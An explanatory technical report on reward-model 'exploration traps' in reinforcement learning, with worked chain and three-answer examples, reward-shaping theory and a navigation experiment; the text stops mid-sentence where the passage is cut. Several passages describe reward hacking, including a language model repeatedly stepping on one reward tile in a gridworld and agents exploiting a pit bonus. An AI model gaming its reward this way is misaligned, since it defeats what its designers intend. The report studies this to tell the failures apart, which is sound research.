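# Reward-model exploration traps: how a learned reward that underrates intermediate behaviour can keep an RL agent from better behaviour

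## What is an exploration trap, and how does it differ from reward hacking?

A reward-model exploration trap is a failure of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system keeps its old behaviour even though a better one exists and would earn the highest score. This happens because the reward model, a learned stand-in for human judgement, gives low scores to the awkward, half-learned behaviour that the system has to pass through to reach the better one. Small changes in the right direction therefore lower the reward, and training undoes them.

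Reward hacking is much better known and is the reverse of an exploration trap, because the system does find high-scoring behaviour, but that behaviour turns out to be bad. The two failures can look identical from outside, but their repairs are close to opposite, so it matters which one you have. Telling them apart requires some vocabulary.

### Learning from a learned reward

An *agent* is a program that acts and receives a number, the *reward*, for what it does. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, given as probabilities, such as going left 70% of the time and right 30% in a given situation. Training changes the policy to increase the reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat that earns +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. It begins by switching the heater on and off at random, which makes the temperature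 swing wildly, and over many episodes it learns a sensible pattern. The thermostat has to try good actions by chance before the reward can reinforce them. *Exploration* means trying actions whose worth is still uncertain, and an agent that stops exploring can only refine what it already does.

Anyone can write down the thermostat's reward. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers of language models learn one from comparisons. Judges see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better. Developers then fit a reward model to those choices, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Write L(y) for the learned score of an answer y. The usual fit assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise contests, under which the probability that a judge prefers answer a to answer b is

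P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(L(a) − L(b))).

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the predicted probabilities. A reward model can therefore underrate an answer only relative to other answers, and in an exploration trap the relevant comparison is with the agent's current behaviour.

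RL usually turns scores into behaviour by *policy gradient*, which samples outputs from the policy, scores them, and shifts the policy in the direction that raises its expected reward. It weights each output by its *advantage*, which is the output's reward minus the policy's current average reward. The direction of the shift is the average of A(y) · ∇ log π(y), where π(y) is the probability of output y and A(y) is its advantage. A positive advantage pushes an output's probability up, and a negative one pushes it down.

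The simplest policies have one adjustable number, a *logit*, for each output, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that the push on an output's logit in such a policy is the output's probability times its advantage, π(y) · A(y). An output with an advantage of 0.5 that turns up once in a thousand samples gets a push of 0.0005. An output with an advantage of only 0.1 that turns up 40% of the time gets 0.04, which is eighty times as much. Training therefore barely reinforces the best behaviour while it is rare, and what the agent learns early on depends on the scores of its frequent outputs.

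Developers often add a brake. The *KL penalty* charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy π₀, normally the model as it stood before this stage of training. The quantity to maximise becomes

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of log(π(y)/π₀(y)), and β sets how heavy the charge is. Raising one answer from 1% of samples to 99% costs about 4.5 on this measure. With β at 0.1, the move pays only if it raises the expected reward by more than 0.45. The brake keeps the agent out of regions where the reward model is unreliable, and it also keeps the agent near its starting point, which is where a trapped agent is anyway. Lambert notes that the penalty has become less common in the training of reasoning models, and that many training codes for them turn it off entirely.

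### The trap

In a hypothetical case, an assistant answers almost every factual question with a confident guess, right or wrong. Users would be better served by an assistant that answers plainly when it knows and admits its ignorance briefly and precisely when it doesn't. The reward model gives this polished behaviour its top score, but the assistant almost never produces it. Occasionally, by chance, it admits doubt clumsily, with a rambling apology or a hedge in the wrong place. This is still better for the user than a confident falsehood, but the reward model scores it below the confident guess, so training makes clumsy admissions rarer. Because similar answers share much of the same machinery inside a neural network, reinforcing clumsy admissions would have made polished ones more likely, but without that reinforcement the assistant keeps guessing.

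Real reward models can give low scores like the one in this story. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of persistent biases in reward models, found that every model tested scored blunt wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer expressed uncertainty, the models' accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average. These measurements don't show whether such scores actually trap an assistant during training.

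To state the definition exactly, call what the agent mostly does now the *default*, and the better behaviour the *target*. *Intermediate behaviour* is whatever lies on the path that learning takes from the default to the target. Write T(y) for the *true reward*, the score that expresses what the designers want. An exploration trap needs three things at once:

1. The learned reward ranks the target highest: L(target) is greater than L(y) for every other behaviour y.
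2. The learned reward underrates intermediate behaviour relative to the default: L(intermediate) − L(default) is smaller than T(intermediate) − T(default).
3. The learner stays at the default because of that underrating, for good or for a very long time.

If any one of these conditions is missing, the problem is a different one. If the top score belongs to bad behaviour, the danger is reward hacking. If the intermediate behaviour really is worse than the default and the reward model scores it accordingly, the learner may still get stuck, but the obstacle is in the task itself and the reward model has made no mistake. The word "because" means that the same learner, restarted from the same point with the intermediate behaviour scored correctly, should get through. If it stays stuck, something other than the underrating is the cause.

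Penalties for intermediate steps can keep an agent from learning better behaviour, at least when people write those penalties by hand. In a navigation task in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), a small penalty for each step off the path reduced the success rate to 0.00, even though it left the best policy unchanged.

### Intermediate is not the same as mediocre

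"Intermediate" can describe position, meaning somewhere on the way to the target, or quality, meaning neither good nor bad. From here on, this report uses it only for position and uses *mediocre* for quality. Shang and colleagues define a mediocre output as one whose true reward is above the policy's current average and below the best available. This definition does not specify whether the output is on the way to the target.

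The two come apart easily. A pianist who switches to a better fingering plays worse for some weeks, and those weeks are on the path although the playing isn't even mediocre. A competent, bland essay structure is mediocre and may be a dead end, since a model that writes it ever more often gets no closer to writing a brilliant one. (The clumsy admission of doubt is arguably both, which is one reason the confusion is so natural.)

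A low score for an intermediate output can keep the learner from reaching better behaviour if that output is a step towards it. If a mediocre output leads nowhere better, a low score may even help, because the learner can otherwise get stuck on such outputs. So knowing that a reward model is too harsh on middling answers is not enough to tell whether it hinders learning.

The meaning of "path" also depends on the task. In a maze, the path is the sequence of steps within a single attempt, and each step can have its own reward. In standard language-model training, as Lambert describes it, an episode is one prompt and one complete answer, and the answer gets a single score. The path then runs across training, because the answers that earn reward early shape the policy that produces later ones.

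### Stuck for good, or just for a very long time

Although the usual kinds of policy give every output a nonzero probability, a learner won't always escape a trap eventually by chance. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy, that a low score for an output very similar to the best one can keep the policy from ever settling on the best one. We call this a *strict trap*.

In other cases the learner would escape after a few billion more samples, but training ends before then. If the policy produces the target once in a million samples and the run draws 100,000, the chance that the target appears at all is a little under 10%, and a single appearance may change very little.

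The term "exploration trap" covers both delays and strict traps because nobody can tell them apart by looking at the agent when the training budget runs out. More training eventually ends a delay, but it doesn't help with a strict trap. Escaping one requires changing the reward, the starting policy or the learning method.

### A pit that looks like reward hacking

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a classroom tool, gives the clearest demonstration of how to distinguish a failure to explore from reward hacking. It uses a 5×5 grid with a hand-written reward. The agent starts in one corner, and reaching the goal in the opposite corner, eight steps away, gives a reward of +10. Entering either of two pits, each four steps from the start, ends the episode. Every ordinary step gives −0.1, and future rewards are discounted by 5% per step.

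The agent learns by *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of estimates of how much reward each move from each square leads to. With 70% probability it takes the move with the highest estimate, and otherwise it moves at random. This common exploration method is called *epsilon-greedy*.

A pit normally gives the agent a reward of −10. Jueng changed this to +5, and the agent ended in a pit in all ten runs, as well as in every training episode. This looks like an agent exploiting a loophole in a badly written reward, which is how Jueng interpreted it at first.

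Even with the bonus for falling into a pit, the best policy under the edited reward still walks to the goal. The shortest route into a pit is worth 5 × 0.95³ minus the discounted penalty for three steps, or about 4.0. The shortest route to the goal is worth 10 × 0.95⁷ minus the discounted penalty for seven steps, or 6.38. The agent doesn't learn this policy because the pit is nearer and ends the episode early, so the goal's higher value rarely gets into the table.

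Entering the pit is better than reaching the goal only when the pit's reward exceeds 7.774. At +20, entering the pit has a value of 16.86 and is the best behaviour under the reward as written. The agent again enters it in all ten runs, but this time it is correctly optimising a reward that is wrong.

So the same behaviour can have two opposite causes, which we can tell apart by comparing it with the behaviour that would maximise the reward the learner trained on. If the learner has reached that optimum and the designers dislike the result, the reward is at fault, as reward hacking requires. In the other case, the optimum is what the designers wanted, but the learner never reached it.

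The pit illustrates the test, but it is not an exploration trap. It is an overrated stopping place, whereas a trap requires underrated places that the agent ought to pass through. The test shows that a learner fell short but not why, so diagnosing a trap also requires correcting the intermediate scores and trying again. The comparison is much rougher for a language model, because nobody can find its best policy exactly, as a computer can on 25 squares.

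An agent can also fail in both ways at once. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put language models into small text-based gridworlds and recorded both the observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers intended. In one of these worlds, Boat Race, the agent should drive laps over arrow tiles that give reward as it passes. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini stepped on and off a single tile instead, which looks like textbook reward hacking. But this earned less observed reward than driving proper laps. GPT-5-mini collected only 9.43 on average, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which drove the laps, collected 24.07.

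That comparison involved no training on the task. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, the gap between observed and hidden reward widened. They attribute this to poor exploration, explaining that the models were competent enough at the start to get stuck on a locally rewarding strategy before finding the safe one.

### The reward-result gap

Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend, has had a category that covers this kind of failure for some time. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes training a reward model on human feedback to learn *what* to achieve, and using reinforcement learning to learn *how* to achieve it. Among five obstacles, it lists reward hacking and, separately, the *reward-result gap*, which is the difference between the reward model and the reward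 function that a perfect observer would infer from the agent's behaviour. Someone who watched the guessing assistant would infer that confident guesses earn the most reward, but the reward model that trained it ranks a well-put admission of ignorance higher.

Leike and colleagues listed many causes, including sparse or badly shaped rewards, training that stalls early and too little exploration. They also pointed out that even agents with provably optimal reasoning about uncertainty can miss the best policy because they explore too little.

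The exploration trap fits slightly awkwardly in this family, because part of the fault lies in the reward model. Leike and colleagues covered that part under another of their obstacles, the distribution of feedback. They argued that a reward model has to be accurate on states the agent has never visited, partly to draw the agent towards good behaviour it hasn't tried. In an exploration trap, the reward model is accurate about the better behaviour but underrates the intermediate behaviour that leads to it.

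The two failures also look different in practice. Leike and colleagues reproduce a plot from an Atari game in which an agent trains against a frozen reward model. The score according to the reward model climbs while the actual game score plummets, so anyone who checks the true score can see that something has gone wrong. In a trapped run, both scores level off together, possibly at a quite respectable level, and the failure is harder to notice because nobody has seen the better behaviour that the agent is missing.

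The remedies for the two problems also conflict. A heavier KL penalty can restrain an agent that is drifting towards an exploit, but it also keeps a trapped agent closer to its default behaviour. More exploration may free the trapped agent, but it gives any agent more chances to find an exploit.

Leike and colleagues also wrote that, depending on the cause of the reward-result gap, the reward model might have to fit the agent's specific shortcomings instead of purely capturing what the human intends. If they are right, nobody can judge a reward model without knowing which agent it will train and how that agent behaves at the start.

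## How can marked-down steps keep an agent from a goal it would be rewarded for reaching?

The mechanism is easiest to see in a ten-step chain, which is small enough to work out by hand. At each step the agent either advances, with probability p, or quits, which ends the episode. The tenth advance completes the task and gets a true reward of 1. Everything else gets 0, so quitting halfway is worth the same as never starting. The learned reward also gives 1 for finishing, but it wrongly subtracts 0.05 for every advance.

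An agent that always advances receives a reward of 1 and ten penalties of 0.05, for a total of 0.5. Quitting at once earns 0, and quitting after k advances earns −0.05k. Always advancing, which is the right policy, therefore scores highest under the learned reward by a comfortable margin. Someone who checked only which behaviour scores highest would find nothing wrong with this reward.

### Which way the slope points

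The agent makes its k-th advance only if it has advanced k times in a row, which has probability p^k. Its expected reward is therefore

J(p) = p^10 − 0.05(p + p^2 + … + p^10).

Policy gradient follows the slope of J:

J′(p) = 10p^9 − 0.05(1 + 2p + 3p^2 + … + 10p^9).

Under the true reward only the first term remains, and it is positive for every p above zero.

Suppose the agent starts at p = 0.5, where it averages about one advance per episode and finishes once in 1,024 episodes. Raising p to 0.51 adds 0.04 advances per episode, which adds 0.002 in penalties, but raises the chance of finishing by only 0.0002. The added penalty is ten times the expected gain from finishing more often, so training lowers p. At p = 0.5, the slope of expected reward with respect to p is about −0.18 under the learned reward and +0.02 under the true one.

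| p | Chance of finishing | Expected learned reward | Slope, true reward | Slope, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | −0.049 | +0.02 | −0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.006 | −0.069 | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.028 | −0.085 | +0.40 | −0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 | −0.071 | +1.34 | +0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | +0.056 | +3.87 | +2.36 |
| 1.0 | 1.000 | +0.500 | +10.00 | +7.25 |

The learned slope changes sign near p = 0.73. An agent that starts above that value learns to always advance, and one that starts below it moves towards always quitting. (In practice the agent adjusts a logit instead of p itself, which multiplies the slope by p(1 − p). That factor is positive, so the boundary doesn't move.) Between 0.73 and about 0.87 the agent earns less than it would by quitting at once, but it still improves. It improves when a small increase in p raises its expected learned reward, and that depends on how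 often it already finishes, which is about one episode in 24 at the boundary.

This is a strict trap. Near p = 0 the slope is −0.05, so every small move away from quitting lowers the expected learned reward, however long training lasts. The case also meets the definition's three conditions: finishing has the highest learned score, a partial attempt scores below quitting immediately although both are truly worth 0, and removing the penalty makes the slope positive again. The training curve would look healthy because expected learned reward rises from −0.049 to almost 0 as the agent gives up.

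A penalty much smaller than 0.05 can have the same effect. At p = 0.5, any penalty above 0.005 per step makes the slope negative, even though ten penalties of 0.005 add up to only a twentieth of the final reward. Longer tasks are vulnerable to far smaller penalties: with twenty steps instead of ten, 0.00001 per step is enough, because an agent at p = 0.5 finishes only once in a million episodes. A reward model would have to be extremely accurate about intermediate steps to avoid errors that small.

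### If each step has its own probability

So far, all ten steps have shared one probability, so what the agent learns at the start of the chain also applies at the end. We now give each step its own probability, starting at 0.5, and work out the value of advancing at each one.

At step 10, advancing costs 0.05 and earns 1, so it is worth 0.95. At step 9, advancing costs 0.05 and leads to step 10, where the agent advances half the time, so it is worth −0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.43. The same calculation gives 0.16 at step 8 and 0.03 at step 7. The value drops below zero at step 6, to −0.03, and falls to about −0.10 by step 1. Quitting is worth 0 at every step, so training at first makes the agent more likely to advance at steps 7 to 10 and less likely to advance at steps 1 to 6.

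Advancing at the early steps can become worthwhile if the agent gets good enough at the late ones. Once the agent reliably finishes from step 7, reaching step 7 is worth 0.8, so advancing at step 6 becomes a good move. The same then happens at step 5, and so on back to the start. But the agent has to reach the late steps to learn anything there, and it faces step 1 in every episode but step 10 in only one episode out of 512. The slope is −0.098 for step 1 and only +0.0019 for step 10. The agent therefore learns not to advance at the early steps before it has learned much at the late ones.

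Marked-down steps never completely block the path to the goal. The agent is penalized only when it advances, so the pressure against advancing fades as advancing becomes rare. With an exact gradient, meaning one computed over all possible episodes instead of estimated from a sample, the agent's visits to the late steps add up without limit, however rare they are. When each step has its own probability, the marked-down steps therefore only delay the agent, which eventually becomes nearly certain to complete step 10, then step 9, and finally the whole chain.

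The delay is so long, though, that with a learning rate of 1 and every probability starting at 0.5, step 6 is still getting worse after 10^100 updates. A real learner works from samples, so it would stop seeing the late steps long before then.

The problem also arises outside the ten-step chain. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) built a chain-like task with separate action probabilities for each state and at most three actions in any state. They gave the learner favourable conditions, with exact gradients, all actions equally likely at first, and episodes that begin equally often in every state. Earlier work had proved that policy gradient eventually reaches the best policy in tasks of this kind, but Li and colleagues proved that the time it takes can grow faster than exponentially with the task's effective length.

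In their construction, each main state in a chain offers an immediate exit with a return of about 0.5 and a longer route with a possible return of nearly 1. The longer route is better only once the agent behaves well in later states. Until then, the probability of choosing it keeps falling, so the agent has to learn the right action from a lower probability than it started with. The time to learn one state is at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time for the state two links nearer the end. Ignoring constants, if the first link, counting from the end, takes 1,000 updates, the third takes 30,000 and the fifth takes more than five million.

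The rewards in that task contain no error, so by the definition used here it is a hard task, not an exploration trap. But it shows that a claim that the learner eventually reaches the goal can be true and still be useless.

*Natural policy gradient*, a different update rule, can help a great deal. It rescales each update so that a state counts equally whether the agent visits it often or rarely. Li and colleagues contrast its known speed, which does not depend on the number of states, with the super-exponential wait. In the chain with separate probabilities, an agent using this rule with exact values for every step would learn the last steps within a few updates and the early steps soon afterwards. The rule doesn't help in the version with a single p, because rescaling one slope can't change its sign. It also doesn't supply information about steps the agent never visits, which a learner that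 works from samples would have to get another way.

Neural networks fall between these two versions of the chain. They share parameters across situations, so discouraging an advance at one step usually discourages it somewhat at others, but they can also learn to treat early and late steps differently. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how close a particular network comes to the strict trap.

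### Errors that cancel

Some wrong scores for intermediate steps don't cause this problem. The theory of *reward shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner, identifies a large class of them.

The theory grew out of the opposite mistake, rewarding intermediate behaviour too much. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward each time it rode towards the goal.

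Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general remedy. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and add to the reward for each move from s to s′ the amount

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, which is 1 in the chain. An agent that gains reward by moving to a higher potential has to pay it back when it moves down again, so circling earns nothing. Ng and colleagues proved that extra rewards of this form never change which policies are best.

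The proof is mostly bookkeeping. Add up the extra rewards over an episode of N moves, and each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the two ends survive:

shaped return = original return + γ^N Φ(last state) − Φ(first state).

The agent can't influence the state it starts in, so the last term is the same for every policy. The other leftover term can change which policy is best, because the agent's choices determine where the episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other with no reward and a potential of 1,000. With little discounting, the agent gets a higher shaped return from the ending with no reward. Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including when it stops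 because time has run out.

In the chain, if the potential is −0.05k after k advances, each advance carries a penalty of 0.05, as in the learned reward. Grześ requires the potential to be zero at every ending, so an agent that quits after three advances gets 0.15 back, and one that finishes gets back all its penalties. The penalties therefore cancel over every episode, J(p) becomes p^10, and the slope at p = 0.5 returns to +0.02.

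The learned reward in the chain subtracts the same 0.05 but adds nothing back when the agent quits, so the subtractions don't cancel. The leftover term changes which ending is best in Grześ's example. In the chain, the best policy stays the same, but an agent at the start of training learns to move away from the goal instead of toward it.

This is consistent with Ng and colleagues' proof that the potential-based form is also *necessary* for keeping the best policies unchanged. As Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the proof means only that no other form is safe in every possible task. In a particular task, other errors, such as the 0.05 penalty, can leave the best policy unchanged. An exploration trap in a step-by-step task needs an error like this, which is too small to change the best policy but too uneven to cancel out.

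Klassen points out that errors that do cancel shift the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount, so they preserve the ranking of all policies, not only which one is best. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) shows that these errors also leave each action's advantage under any given policy unchanged, so they don't change the exact policy gradient.

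Learners that rely on approximations have less protection. A learner that discounts the future more steeply than the potential assumes gives too little weight to the later refund compared with the immediate penalty. In the refunded chain, an agent that has made three advances can take another 0.05 penalty or quit and receive 0.15, so it quits if it looks only one move ahead. Schulman and colleagues deliberately combine shaping with a steeper discount. This credits good actions immediately and makes the gradient estimates less noisy if the potential accurately predicts future reward, but it biases the gradient if the prediction is wrong.

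Learners such as Q-learning are weak in a different way because their value estimates also determine which experience they get. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization Are Equivalent*, proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect on such a learner as starting it with different value estimates. In the refunded chain, the learner behaves as if its initial estimates fell by 0.05 with each step forward. More experience would correct these estimates, but the learner may rarely get it. If quitting looks best everywhere and the agent moves at random 30% of the time, as in Jueng's grid, it advances with probability 0.15 at each step and finishes about once in 170 million episodes.

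Adding the same constant to every potential cannot change the best policy, but it can change how well the shaping works. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found this in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, both for learners that keep a table of values and for neural networks. Bahrpeyma concludes more generally that the shaping theorems show which extra rewards are safe, but not how quickly an agent will learn.

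A learned reward's errors are unlikely to cancel. They cancel only if the reward adds back, when the agent gives up, exactly what it deducted as the agent moved towards the goal, and the usual fitting procedure doesn't enforce this. Reward code written by language models isn't guaranteed to meet this condition either. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its generated rewards, some of which penalise stagnation, do not follow the potential-based form and do not guarantee that the best policy remains the best under them.

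### A small penalty on an invisible path

The navigation experiment in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (August 2026) is the closest thing to the chain in an actual training run. In the task, MysteryPath, an agent must cross a grid along a hidden path. It sees only its own position and the goal. If it steps off the path, it falls and goes back to the start. The path stays the same within an episode, which lasts at most 128 steps, and changes with each new one. The sensible strategy is to test a step, remember where it led to a fall, and try again.

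In the basic version, the agent gets +1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. The penalty version also subtracts 1/128, or about 0.008, for each step off the path. The experiment trained six network designs, five with some form of memory and one without, ten times each for 20 million steps. It used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method that Li and colleagues consider related to natural policy gradient.

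Without the penalty, the five designs with memory reached the goal in 14% to 20% of test episodes, and the one without memory in 6%. The success rate was 0% for all six when the penalty was added.

In the training records, falls per episode dropped to zero and episodes ran for the full 128 steps. The agents kept moving fairly randomly, but only over tiles they already knew to be safe. In the penalty runs without a bonus, they never reached the goal in 20 million steps, so they had no +1 to learn from, and any advantage PPO has in using its data couldn't help.

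The paper states that the penalty left the best policy unchanged. This is true for an agent that already knew the path, because such an agent never falls. A real agent has to probe for the path, and the penalty slightly lowers its reward when it falls. One design, GatedDeltaNet, later escaped the trap and reached the goal in about two thirds of episodes, with 6.7 falls per episode. The penalties for those falls totalled 0.05 per episode, far less than the reward it earned, so staying on the safe tiles was a bad policy even with the penalty.

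An exploration bonus, which is extra reward for unfamiliar observations, got the agents out of the trap. The experiment tried two such bonuses. E3B gives a reward at every step, based on how much the current observation differs from earlier ones in the episode. NovelD gives a reward only when the agent sees something for the first time in the episode, and only if it is more novel than the observation before it.

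| Network design | No penalty, no bonus | Penalty, no bonus | Penalty + E3B | Penalty + NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

RetNet and GatedDeltaNet recovered to between 0.55 and 0.59. Each of the five designs with memory ended up close to what it achieved with the same bonus and no penalty. This suggests that once the trap was gone, memory limited how well they did, because falling more often only helps an agent that can remember where it fell.

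The paper argues that the bonuses did not work simply by outweighing the penalty. E3B's average bonus per step was 2.6 times the penalty and NovelD's was only 0.3 times, yet both rescued GatedDeltaNet equally well. These averages are weak evidence, because they cover every step, while the penalty applies only to falls. NovelD gives most of its bonus on first visits, when an agent is likely to fall, so it may well have outweighed the penalty at those steps. Over a full 128-step episode, its average bonus adds up to about 0.29, several times the total penalty for GatedDeltaNet's falls.

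Results from two other versions of the reward support the same mechanism. In one, the agent got a reward of less than 0.001 each time it returned to a tile it already knew. Success without a bonus fell to between 0.02 and 0.07 in the designs with memory. Rewarding the default has a similar effect to penalising the alternatives, since learning depends on the difference between them. In the other version, the agent got 0.1 for each step of progress along the path. Success without a bonus then reached 0.75 for RetNet and 0.67 for GatedDeltaNet.

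This is good causal evidence because the comparison changes the reward but keeps the task, networks and training settings the same. The penalty accounts for the fall from 14–20% to zero, but not for the gap between 20% and the much higher scores that some of these networks can reach. More importantly, the researchers wrote the penalty by hand, and no reward model learned it from human judgements. The experiment therefore shows what such an error would do to a learner, but not how often reward models make it.

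The same paper also reports a matched penalty that did no harm. In MemoryS13, the agent sees an object near the start, walks down a corridor and has to choose the matching object at a junction. The penalty was 1/845 per movement, scaled to the longer time limit of 845 steps. GRU, LSTM and RetNet scored about 0.50 with or without it, the same as guessing at the junction. GatedDeltaNet fell from 0.76 to 0.68 and Mamba-2 from 0.86 to 0.79, but separate runs of the same design differed by more than that.

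The paper attributes the difference to MemoryS13 having no state where the agent can wait without penalty. But its own appendix describes an action called "done" that carries no penalty and lets the agent do exactly that. The chain suggests a likelier reason, which is that the reward for going on is frequent enough from the start to outweigh the penalties. An agent that walks to the junction and guesses wins half the time, and the penalties for a walk of a few dozen moves add up to only a few hundredths. In MysteryPath, an untrained agent is penalized for nearly every discovery and almost never reaches the goal.

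## How can the trap arise when only finished answers are scored?

In the chain and in MysteryPath, the agent has to take penalized steps before it can collect the reward at the end. A language model usually gets a single score for its complete answer, so the guessing assistant doesn't have to produce a clumsy admission of doubt before a polished one. If it produces a polished admission by chance, that answer gets the top score and training reinforces it.

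Giving clumsy admissions a low score can still make polished ones less likely, because similar answers rely on shared parts of the network. This carry-over is called *generalisation*, and developers usually want it. If clumsy admissions are common and polished ones are rare, this effect can outweigh the boost that polished ones get from their top score.

### How one answer's score moves another answer

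Shang and colleagues worked this out for a *linear softmax policy*, which is about the simplest policy whose answers share parameters. Every answer y has a fixed list of numbers φ(y), its *feature vector*. One number might stand for how much doubt the answer expresses, another for its length. The policy has a list of adjustable weights θ, one for each feature. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results gives the answer's logit:

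z(y) = φ(y) · θ.

The probability π(y) is e^z(y) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all answers.

The same multiply-and-add operation on two feature vectors gives their *inner product*, φ(u) · φ(y), which measures how much the two answers overlap. It is positive if they share features, zero if they are unrelated (*orthogonal*) and negative if their features are mostly opposed. The inner product of a vector with itself is its squared length, ‖φ(y)‖².

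Policy gradient moves the weights in the direction of the average of A(u) · ∇ log π(u). In a linear softmax policy, ∇ log π(u) equals φ(u) minus the policy's average feature vector. That average is the same for every answer, and the advantages average to zero, so it drops out. The weights therefore move in the direction

Σ π(u) · A(u) · φ(u),

where the sum runs over all answers u. To find out what this does to the logit of one particular answer y, we take the inner product with φ(y) and separate y's own term from the rest:

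rate of change of z(y) = π(y) · A(y) · ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(u) · A(u) · φ(u) · φ(y), with the second sum over all u other than y.

This is Shang and colleagues' Proposition 1. The first term is the answer's effect on its own logit, which is its push (probability times advantage) scaled by the squared length of its feature vector. The second term is the carry-over, which is the sum of every other answer's push, each weighted by that answer's overlap with y.

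If all answers are orthogonal, there is no carry-over between them. The logit of the highest-scoring answer then never falls, because that answer always has a positive advantage, however badly the reward model scores the others. A strict trap in this setting therefore requires overlap between answers.

### Three answers

Suppose the assistant can give only three answers: a polished admission (the target), a clumsy admission (the intermediate) and a confident guess (the default). Their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −0.2. The reward model scores the target and the default correctly but gives the intermediate −1.

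The target's feature vector has a squared length of 2.25, and the intermediate and default vectors each have a squared length of 1. The inner product of the target and intermediate vectors is 1.4, close to the maximum of 1.5 for vectors of these lengths. The default vector is orthogonal to both. With the starting probabilities below, the average learned score is −0.54.

| Answer | Probability | Learned score | Advantage | Push (probability × advantage) | Rate of change of logit |
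|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.05 | 1 | +1.54 | +0.077 | −0.149 |
| Intermediate | 0.50 | −1 | −0.46 | −0.230 | −0.122 |
| Default | 0.45 | −0.2 | +0.34 | +0.153 | +0.153 |

The target's logit falls even though its advantage is by far the largest. Its own update adds 0.077 × 2.25 = 0.173, but the carry-over from the intermediate subtracts 0.230 × 1.4 = 0.322, for a total of about −0.15.

If the reward model gives the intermediate its correct score of 0.8, the average score becomes 0.36 and the intermediate's advantage becomes +0.44. The target's own contribution falls to +0.072 because the average is higher. The carry-over from the intermediate contributes +0.308, most of the total, so the target's logit rises at a rate of 0.38.

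These are only the rates at the start. To see whether the policy recovers later, we can follow the ratio of the target's probability to the intermediate's. The logarithm of this ratio changes at the difference between the two logit rates, which is

0.85 × (push on target) + 0.4 × (push on intermediate).

The 0.85 is 2.25 − 1.4, and the 0.4 is 1.4 − 1. With the low score, this comes to 0.065 − 0.092 = −0.027, so the ratio falls.

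The ratio also keeps falling. It would rise only if it exceeded a threshold, which is 0.47 times the intermediate's shortfall from the average score, divided by the target's lead over the average. At the start, the threshold is 0.14 and the ratio is 0.10. Exact gradient steps that are small enough never lower the average learned score. As the average rises, the intermediate's shortfall grows and the target's lead shrinks, which raises the threshold. Since the ratio starts below the threshold and falls as the threshold rises, it can never reach it.

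Since the ratio can't exceed 0.10, the target's probability can't exceed one in eleven. A similar argument shows that the target's logit falls and the default's rises throughout, so the policy ends up guessing every time.

With the correct score, the logarithm of the ratio changes at the rate

0.09 · π(target) · π(intermediate) + π(default) · (1.02 · π(target) + 0.4 · π(intermediate)).

Every term is positive, so the ratio can only rise, and the policy ends at the target.

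Shang and colleagues treat training as continuous, which is a good approximation when the learning rate is small. One unit of time corresponds to 100 updates at a learning rate of 0.01. By time 10, the low score has reduced the target's probability from 5% to about 0.8% and raised the default's to 88%. With the correct score, the target is at 15% by then and the intermediate at 79%. The target doesn't overtake the intermediate until around time 80, so even the successful run produces clumsy admissions for a long time.

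The example meets the three conditions for an exploration trap, although the intermediate starts out slightly more common than the default. The result doesn't depend on this. If the default starts at 90%, the intermediate at 9% and the target at 1%, the policy still ends at the default when the intermediate is scored too low, and at the target when the intermediate is scored correctly.

### The general result

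Theorem 4 in Shang and colleagues' paper compares two training runs from the same starting policy. One uses the true reward, and the other uses a learned reward that differs only in its score for the intermediate. The theorem makes these assumptions:

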